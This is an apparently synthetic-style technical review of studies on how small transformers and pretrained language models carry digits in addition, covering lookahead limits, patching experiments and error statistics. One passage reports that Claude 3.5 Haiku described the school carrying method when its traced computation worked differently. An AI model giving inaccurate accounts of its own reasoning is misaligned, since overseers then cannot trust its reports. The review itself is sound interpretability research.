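A sum can contain many carries without a long chain, because each column may create its own carry. In *Masked Diffusion Training Induces Resampling-like Carry Representations in Addition*, Jeong and Park (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add two six-digit numbers using sums with few carries. They then tested the models on sums with more than two carries, which was more than the models had seen in training.

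Masked diffusion models did better on these high-carry sums than autoregressive models, which write one token after another. Resampling the training data largely closed the gap, so the advantage can be explained without a carry procedure that only diffusion models can learn.

In both kinds of model, Jeong and Park found that attention gathered the information needed to add the digits, and the feed-forward layer made the answer easier for a linear probe to read. The models differed in the state between attention and the feed-forward layer. In the diffusion models, a larger share of the variation in this state lay along the direction that separates carry from no-carry cases. Jeong and Park proved in a simplified mathematical model that a larger share makes the distinction more robust to disturbances near the boundary.

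They also froze everything up to that state and retrained only the feed-forward layer. The models kept the same ranking by accuracy, which is causal evidence that the difference lies in the attention output or earlier. The evidence that the carry direction itself is responsible is correlational, because they did not change that direction while holding the rest of the state fixed.

The test sums had as many digits as the training sums, so the results do not measure length generalization. They are also weak evidence about long chains, because if the test sums were otherwise random, a rule that could carry across only one nine would still get about 97% of them right. A carry that crosses two nines involves three carries, so training sums with at most two carries could not have contained one. Testing sums with such carries separately would show whether either kind of model extends its carry rule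 to them.

*NCPU* (2026) reports a threshold of this kind in a different architecture, a grid of cells that all apply the same local rule. The grid generalized reliably to longer binary sums only if its training included passing a carry through an intermediate position.

### Hard carries in three-digit sums

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained six-layer transformers to add two, three or four numbers between 0 and 999 and write the answer in reverse. They tested the models on three-digit numbers chosen to be difficult. In the hard-carry test, every column produces the largest possible carry, which is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. In the edge-result test, the total is within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, as in 890 + 109 = 999.

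| Numbers added | Hard-carry accuracy | Edge-result accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.99% | 98.03% |
| 3 | 99.48% | 97.22% |
| 4 | 95.17% | 95.25% |

When the model adds two numbers, the hard-carry score is good evidence that it carries correctly at the trained length. A rule that could not carry across any nines would fail on about 30% of these sums, and one that could carry across only one would fail on about 3%. The model must therefore usually carry across two nines, the most that a three-digit sum allows. But nearly all of these hard-carry sums do not contain two nines in a row, so the test is easier than the one of the same name that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used for 50-digit sums.

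Edge-result sums of two numbers are closer to that earlier test. In most of them, the tens and hundreds columns both sum to 9, and a carry either runs all the way up or never starts. The model scored slightly lower on them, but not necessarily because it had trouble carrying. Zhao and colleagues selected models with over 97% accuracy on ordinary sums, so a score of 98% may be no worse than usual.

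Accuracy on hard carries fell as the models had to add more numbers at once. With four numbers, a carry can take four values instead of two, and the incoming carry can affect the outgoing one for more column sums. The models may also have been less accurate on ordinary four-number sums, so the carry step may not explain the whole decline.

### Learning the highest digit first

Zhao and colleagues' main finding was that models learned the leading digit first and the units last, even with reversed output. One would expect the opposite, since school addition starts with the units. The order was the same for sums of two and four numbers, with different random seeds, and in larger models.

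Zhao and colleagues attribute the order to how easily each relationship in the data can be learned. They measured these relationships using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In random sums, knowing a number's hundreds digit helps predict the thousands digit of the total, because larger numbers tend to give larger totals. Knowing one digit alone doesn't help predict the answer digit in its own column, because the other digits in the column are random. It does help once the carry out of that column is also known, because the carry narrows the possible column sums. The training loss fell sharply each time the model's predictions began to reflect another of these relationships.

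That match is a correlation, but the researchers also intervened in training. When they replaced the thousands digit in each sum of four numbers with a random digit from 0 to 3, the reversed-output models failed to learn any lower digit. Random targets might have disrupted training, so they also tried keeping the correct digit and ignoring the models' errors on it. After 800,000 training steps, the other three digits were still wrong about 90% of the time, no better than chance, including the units digit, which requires no carry.

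The experiments show that, in this setting, learning the lower digits depended on learning the highest one. They don't show how the finished model carries, because a model might learn the digits from the top down and still read each carry from the previous column once trained. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that reversed output leads a model directly to the school method. Zhou, Alon and colleagues interpreted a sudden drop in their reversed models' training loss as the moment the models learned the right algorithm. Zhao and colleagues saw several such drops, one for each digit.

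Partly trained models also gave answers that were close to the correct total while many lower digits were wrong. The differences from the correct total followed a bell curve that narrowed with training. An answer that is off by one in a high column may therefore come from a rough estimate of the total, without a carry step.

### Runs of carry-sensitive digits

Accuracy can also fall with chain length because a model has seen too little data. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) mainly studies one step of the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number n and replaces an odd one with 3n + 1. It does not study addition of two numbers, but multiplying by 3 also produces carries, and the base in which the number is written determines how far they travel.

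In base 8, the digits 2 and 5 are carry-sensitive, meaning the carry they pass on depends on the carry they receive. A run of them acts like a run of nines in addition. Base 6 has no carry-sensitive digits, so each carry depends only on the digit just below. Models needed about 400 training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 but about 6,000 in base 8. When the task changed to 5n + 1, the advantage moved to bases divisible by 5, as expected from the carry structure. Because Gomezjurado Gonzalez deliberately varied the base and the multiplier, this is good evidence that carry-sensitive digits make the task harder to learn.

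Models trained on slightly too few numbers to reach 90% accuracy did worse on odd inputs in bases 8 and 16 as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew. The decline remained when the training set was twice as large. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had not planned this analysis and describes it as exploratory. Training and test numbers came from the same range, up to 200,000, so the analysis does not test inputs longer than those in training.

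With enough data, the models reached essentially full accuracy in every base. This means the architecture could handle the runs that occurred, and errors on long runs reflected incomplete learning. An addition model that fails on long chains might also need only more examples of them, as the balanced training of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues suggests.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez also found that a linear probe could read the carry into the second-lowest digit perfectly from an untrained model, and even from the raw input digits. Successful carry probes in addition models are therefore not evidence of learning unless they are compared with these two baselines.

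### How far errors can identify a mechanism

If changing the column that decides the carry leaves a model's answer the same, the model is not carrying correctly. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from predicting each error in advance. Kim and No's local rule predicted which digit would be wrong and whether it would be too high or too low, and it was right in all 751 cases where the model wrote that digit before any in the run. A noisy carry step would not fail so consistently. Such a pattern rules out a true carry step in the computation behind those answers, but the units-first results show that the same model may carry correctly when it writes in another order.

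A gradual fall in accuracy as carry chains get longer is more ambiguous, because it could come from a noisy step, incomplete training or a mixture of lookahead limits at different positions. If errors are no more common on sums with long carry chains, something other than carrying probably limits the model. Ibrahimli and colleagues found this pattern in their looped adder until the numbers approached the adder's maximum length. The pattern doesn't show how the model carries.

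Some errors look like carrying errors but occur because the model learned the wrong role for a digit. Shintani further trained models that had learned two-digit sums on the three-digit layout, using only numbers below 100. In their training data, the hundreds digit was always 0 or 1, because it could only be a carry from the tens. On true three-digit sums, the models then tended to write the hundreds digit as if this were still the case. Targeted examples reversed this tendency, but the same amount of extra ordinary data did not.

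A test of hard carries can also be too easy. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), sums with a carry through every column were the easiest group, and sums whose digits only suggested a long chain were the hardest. Tests of small transformers should include sums of the second kind, because a model that carries whenever the digits include many nines would pass a test that lacked them.

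Correct answers on random sums remain the weakest evidence of a true carry algorithm, and testing constructed sums with long carry chains is more informative than testing more random ones. If a model makes no errors on 500 constructed sums in which a carry passes through at least ten consecutive digit pairs that each sum to nine, its failure rate on such sums is probably below 0.6%. Finding 500 such cases by chance would take about 120 billion random 100-digit sums.

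## Carries in pretrained language models

Researchers know the range of lengths that a small transformer trained only on addition has seen. A pretrained language model's training text contains sums of many lengths, and usually nobody knows how long the longest were. A right answer to a 40-digit sum therefore may not be extrapolation, and a wrong one may only mean that such sums were rare in training. Researchers can still lengthen the carry chain while keeping the numbers short, so these models are better suited to testing how far a carry can propagate than to testing length generalization.

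Pretrained models normally write the most significant digit first, so they cannot use the previous-column shortcut. Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and Gemma use one token per digit, while Llama 3 and GPT-5 put up to three digits in one token and so write up to three answer digits at once.

How a model reaches its answer also matters. If it writes the answer directly, it must work out every carry that affects a token before writing that token. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can record each carry in the text. If it runs a program to do the addition, the answer is no evidence of how the model itself handles carries. The studies of model internals below mostly concern direct answers.

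### Attention heads that carry over short distances

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* that ChatGPT 4 is likely to answer 900,000 when asked for 633331 + 266667 without programming. The correct answer is 899,998. The four middle columns each sum to 9 and the units sum to 8, so there is no carry, but the model has to determine this before it writes the first digit.

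One study tested Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma-7B on two kinds of sums that look almost alike. In 13337 + 16663, a carry starts in the units column, passes through three columns whose digits sum to 9, and changes the first digit. In 13337 + 16662, the same three columns sum to 9 but no carry starts. When there were no such columns, Mistral correctly answered 99% of the sums with a carry and 98% of those without. When there were three, it correctly answered 30% and 80%.

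The two kinds of sums require different first digits, so if a model did not use the column that decides the carry, its accuracies on the two kinds could add up to at most 100%. Mistral's add up to 110%, so it makes little use of that column. Gemma-7B scored 81% on the sums with a carry and 37% on those without, a total of 118%. Its high score on carries therefore mostly reflects carrying whenever there is a run of nines.

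To find how the carry reaches the first digit, Wang and colleagues used activation patching. They copied the information that an attention head reads at the deciding digit from a sum with a carry into the matching sum without one. When the carry came from the neighbouring column, patching a single head in Mistral raised the probability of the carried digit by up to 52 percentage points. When the carry had to cross one nine, the largest effect was 2 points.

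The length of the numbers does not explain this difference. With two extra digits on each side, the direct carry still had a 54-point effect in a six-digit sum, while a carry across one nine had a 2-point effect in a three-digit sum. This is direct evidence of range-limited carrying, because the same intervention works for a carry from the next column but barely works for a carry from one column further away.

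Ablation confirms that the heads matter for direct carries. Stopping the two most influential heads from attending to the deciding digits lowered accuracy on direct carries from 99% to 35% in Mistral and from 99% to 1% in Gemma. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by only two or three points. Nearly all the wrong answers differed from the correct answer only by the missing carry.

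Wang and colleagues also conclude that different heads handle carries of different lengths. The most influential heads do change with the length of the carry chain, but this claim is much weaker because those heads have very little effect when the chain contains one or more nines.

In another experiment, the researchers corrected Mistral's attention while it added random numbers. A separate program worked out whether each digit should receive a carry and which column the carry started in, then strengthened or removed the relevant heads' attention to that column. Mistral's accuracy on 20-digit sums rose from under 3% to 38%.

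This gain shows that about a third of the 20-digit sums had failed only because of carrying. It is not evidence that the model could already find the carries itself, because the program supplied the true ones. Short lookahead cannot explain all of Mistral's failures, since a rule that never carried across a nine would still get about 40% of random 20-digit sums right. At this length, most of Mistral's errors came from adding digits from the wrong columns. At 60 digits, accuracy stayed below 1% even when the program supplied the carries.

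### What fine-tuning added

Wang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Gemma2-2B, on more additions. Three-fifths of the training sums contained runs of nines up to a chosen length, half of them with a carry and half without. The rest were random pairs of numbers with up to 80 digits.

The model kept its old mechanism for direct carries and developed a second one for longer chains. In the second mechanism, one head gathers information about the operand digits before the equals sign. Another then attends from the equals sign to the digit where the carry starts, skipping the nines in between. Ablating either head left accuracy on direct carries at 100% but cut accuracy on carries across three nines from nearly 100% to 55% or less.

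This looks like the search for the nearest column that does not sum to 9. Such a search would be a true carry algorithm if it had no limit, but accuracy fell sharply once chains were longer than those in training. In a model trained on carries across at most nine nines, patching any single head had no significant effect when the chain had eleven. Training had included far longer numbers than these tests used, so unfamiliar positions are an unlikely cause, and the search itself seems to have a limited range.

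### Do these models look ahead only one digit?

Baeumel and colleagues propose that pretrained models predict each carry from the next lower column alone and guess when that column leaves the carry undecided. The first section described this rule for two numbers. With more numbers, carries can be larger and more column sums leave the carry undecided. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens digits sum to 28, and the carry from the units, which the rule ignores, could be anything from 0 to 3. The correct carry into the hundreds is 3, but the rule only narrows it to 2 or 3 and picks one at random.

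They predict that the rule gets the first digit right 87.8% of the time with four numbers and 54.0% with eleven, again treating all column sums as equally likely. With uniform digits, the rule has to guess for k − 1 of the ten possible last digits of the column sum when adding k numbers. For up to ten numbers, its accuracy is then

1 − (k − 1)/20,

which gives the earlier figure of 95% for two numbers, 85% for four and 55% for ten.

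In Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models, accuracy fell as the sums included more numbers, roughly along the predicted curve but lower when there were many numbers. Baeumel and colleagues call the curve an upper bound, but a model limited to one column could beat it by choosing the more likely carry. With four numbers, the carry out of the units column is 0 in only 7% of sums and 3 in only 2%, so always choosing the more likely carry would get the first digit right 95% of the time. The measured decline fits random guessing, but adding many numbers may also be harder for models for other reasons.

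Their tests with two three-digit numbers are more informative. When the tens digits did not sum to 9, the models wrote the correct hundreds digit at least 96% of the time. When they did, the results were:

| Model | Correct when a carry crosses the tens | Correct when no carry starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 71% | 148% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68% | 75% | 143% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 80% | 174% |

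A model that ignored the units would have a total of about 100%, so all three must use the units in many of these sums. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to carry when the carry is uncertain, but that tendency alone would have made it fail most sums in the second group. On ordinary two-number sums, Gemma wrote the first digit correctly 98.8% of the time, which is better than the rule allows. These models' lookahead seems reliable for one column and gradually less reliable beyond it.

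The Mistral result also suggests that patching one head at a time underestimated the effect of a carry across one nine. The carry affects Mistral's answers more than the measured 2 points would imply, perhaps because several heads convey it together.

Baeumel and colleagues tested the direct carry, from one column to the next, by intervening on Gemma-2-9B. They took feed-forward neurons that an earlier study had associated with the tens digit and copied their activity from 347 + 482, where the tens create a carry, into 347 + 231, where they don't. If these neurons signal the carry, the hundreds digit should change from 5 to 6. Across 200 such tests, the probability of the original digit fell by about 50 percentage points and that of the next digit rose by about 49. The first sum's hundreds digit is 8, so the intervention did not just transfer that sum's answer. This is good evidence for a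 one-column carry signal, but the experiment did not test whether the model uses another route for carries from more distant columns.

Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as one token and was almost perfect on the same three-digit tests. Six-digit numbers take two tokens each, and the difficulty returned at the boundary between those tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds digits add to nine, so a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds into the thousands. A model that treated each block of three digits as a single column would have no trouble with this carry, because 382 + 634 is clearly more than 999. Llama-3-70B wrote the correct thousands digit in only 48% of such sums, compared with 67% when the carry came directly from the hundreds and 79% when there was no carry. Grouping digits into larger tokens therefore does not reduce addition to a simpler problem with fewer columns.

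### A carry as an estimate

Limited precision could produce a short lookahead without any fixed limit on columns. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, define a quantity that they call the carry potential. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next lower column, r₂ the sum in the column below that, and so on, then

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For example, if the next two columns sum to 9 and 13, Φ is 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03 and the carry is 1.

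They propose that a language model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is about

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Mistakes should therefore cluster where Φ is close to a whole number.

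They tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with sums of three 10-digit numbers. The model answered directly, and they counted only the first wrong digit in each answer. Errors did cluster near whole numbers, and the formula fitted best with σ at about 0.05. Applying that value to sums of two numbers, purely as an illustration, shows how the idea differs from one-digit lookahead:

| Sums of the columns below, from the nearest | Φ | Carry due? | Chance of error if σ = 0.05 | Chance of error with one-digit lookahead |
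|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 5 | 1.25 | Yes | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 10, 2 | 1.02 | Yes | 34% | 0% |
| 9, 2 | 0.92 | No | 5% | 50% |
| 9, 13 | 1.03 | Yes | 27% | 50% |
| 9, 9, 13 | 1.003 | Yes | 48% | 50% |

Each extra nine brings Φ about ten times closer to a whole number, so after two nines the model can do little better than chance. A noisy estimate could therefore look like a short lookahead on long chains. The two accounts give different predictions for the second and third rows, so sums of these kinds would be an easy way to compare them.

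Most of the evidence for the estimate is correlational. The curve fits the error rates well, with an R² of 0.80, and the fitted noise rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. Wen and colleagues also used probes to compare the model's column sums with its carries. Combining a probe's reading of the column sum with the true carry gave the correct digit 96% of the time, while combining the true column sum with a probe's reading of the carry did so only 90.5% of the time. The model's carry information therefore seems less reliable than its column sums.

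Their causal test is less convincing. They pushed the model's final internal state from one typical of "4 with a carry of 1" towards one typical of "5 with a carry of 2", and the output changed from 4 to 5. States near a boundary needed a smaller push. But the two typical states differ in the answer digit as well as the carry, so a push towards the second would favour a 5 even if the model had no separate carry estimate.

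### Algorithm, estimate or a collection of rules

Two well-known studies of language models describe addition without a distinct carry step. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue that models use a "bag of heuristics". According to *AI-rithmetic*, Nikankin's team found that a sum activates several independent mechanisms, each flawed, which together favour the correct answer. The team mainly studied Llama models on problems whose answers fit in one token.

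In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the approximate size of the total, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. The model does not need an explicit carry, because the estimate indicates which number ending in 5 is right. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

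These accounts conflict over what a carry is inside a model. The interventions by Wang and colleagues and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that it is a signal from the neighbouring column that can be changed without changing the column sum. In the Claude account, the carry is only implicit in the size of the total, which is closer to the carry potential. If a model uses a bag of heuristics, it may have no single component that represents the carry.

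Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks. The carry in 36 + 59 does not pass through a column whose digits sum to nine, and a model that writes a short answer as one token does not have to keep its carries consistent across tokens, so neither study tests long carry chains. The mechanisms could also coexist, with an approximate total helping to choose the leading digit and direct carry signals correcting the digits after it.

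### Errors on sums of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic*, published by Google researchers in February 2026, tested larger models on random sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits. Each model received 100 sums of each length and an instruction to write only the answer. Some models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can reason before answering, so their answers were not necessarily direct. Every model without access to code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer.

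Two kinds of mistakes accounted for most wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the answer begins as if the model had shifted one number sideways before adding. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one because the model either carried from a total of 9 in the next lower place or failed to carry from a total of 10 there, where the total includes any incoming carry.

| Model | Errors explained by misalignment or close carries | More common kind |
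|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carries |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

Carrying was thus the main difficulty for only one of these three. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end, which may make the columns harder to match.

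The researchers then asked whether close carry errors occur independently. If they do, a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. A random 75-digit sum contains about 15 close carries, so if p is 2.5%, the model would get all of them right in 0.975^15, or 68%, of such sums. The figure would be 95% for 10-digit sums, which contain about two close carries, and 60% for 100-digit sums, which contain about 20.

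They tested the idea on sums with exactly 15 close carries, setting p to match each model's overall error rate on those sums. They then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first error. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry.

### What a constant error rate can and cannot show

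A constant error rate could come from a general carry step that occasionally fails, but limited lookahead would produce almost the same pattern on random sums. A forward-writing model that can carry across one nine but not two would make its first mistake at the top of a longer chain. Such chains account for about one close carry in 40, which gives the 2.5% used above. Separate runs of nines in a random sum are also nearly independent, so the model's mistakes would be too. A collection of heuristics could have a constant average error rate for the same reason, if each rule fails on particular digits that turn up at random.

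Sorting the errors by the digits below them would distinguish these possibilities. Nearly half of all close carries involve no column whose own digits sum to 9. In these cases, the digits sum to 10 and no carry comes in, or they sum to 8 and one does. If a general step fails at random, nearly half the errors should be in these cases. If limited lookahead is the cause, almost none should be, and the errors should begin at a particular number of nines. Heuristics would probably produce error rates that depend on the specific digits in a column, even when the column sum and carry are the same. *AI-rithmetic* combines all close carries, so its published error shares don't show which explanation is correct.

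In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested language models without tools on addition and two other repetitive tasks. They rejected the exponential decline in accuracy that independent errors would produce for all 19 combinations of model and task, including four on addition. Accuracy stayed high for longer than an exponential decline would predict, then fell more steeply.

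| Model, tested in 2025 | Digits at which addition accuracy fell to half |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 |
| Grok-4 | 73 |

The two findings are compatible if the chance of a slip is roughly constant within one sum but higher in longer sums. Misalignment could also become more common with length, and Hou and colleagues did not separate it from carrying errors. Limited lookahead alone does not fit their curves, because on random sums it would fail at a nearly constant rate per digit, so accuracy would decline almost exponentially. A procedure that degrades on longer inputs fits better and is consistent with the plateau and steep fall that Raju and Netrapalli found.

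These systems date from 2025 and newer models have replaced all of them, so their scores are weak evidence of what models in late 2026 can do.

### Carries written in the text

A model that writes out each step, starting from the units, can carry through a long run of nines one easy step at a time instead of having to look ahead across the whole run. It still has to find the right digits and continue to the end. In a small trial reported in November 2026, Qwen2.5-1.5B was asked to reason step by step and solved 15% of 15-digit sums and none of the twenty 20-digit sums. On 19 of those twenty, it gave no final answer within the 1,536-token limit.

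*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compared written and internal carries in two-, four- and six-digit sums by Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from several stages of training. Only the final version, which had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, was significantly more accurate (by 6.2 percentage points) when it wrote its reasoning. Other versions also did better when they continued from the final version's reasoning than when they used their own, so the benefit came at least partly from the text.

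Linear probes could read the carries from the model's internal states, but changing those states rarely changed the answer as expected. The strictest test used 64 pairs of sums that differed in whether one column received a carry, chosen so that switching the carry should change only that column's answer digit. Activation patching never produced the expected answer. A method that learns which part of the state to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases in the final version of the model and 1.6% in the earliest.

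Failed patches are only weak evidence against an internal carry, and a model that writes out its reasoning may also be able to read the original carry from the earlier text. But the difference from the direct-answer experiments is a reason not to assume that a model uses the same carry mechanism in both settings.

When a model uses a calculator or writes code to add, its answers don't show whether the model itself uses a carry algorithm. In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate with code execution, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or copying its result incorrectly.

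### Perfect scores with a known carry limit

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) provides an unusually clear case of limited lookahead because the circuit's design is known. An AI coding agent added new attention heads and neurons to two small Qwen2.5 models and set their weights without training them on sums. The agent could run the models on numbers of up to 12 digits, but in all ten attempts the finished model correctly answered all 100 random test sums at each length up to 30 digits.

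By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of the larger model on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits gave 91.5% accuracy at those lengths, 13% on sums of 13 to 20 digits and 0% beyond that. The written circuits extrapolated to longer numbers, and the models could barely add the longest ones before.

Yet according to the agent's reports, all ten circuits can pass a carry across only a limited number of columns. Depending on the circuit, a run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9 can make it fail. Even if the weakest circuit failed whenever a carry had to cross five or more such columns, it would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of making any errors on its 3,000 random test sums.
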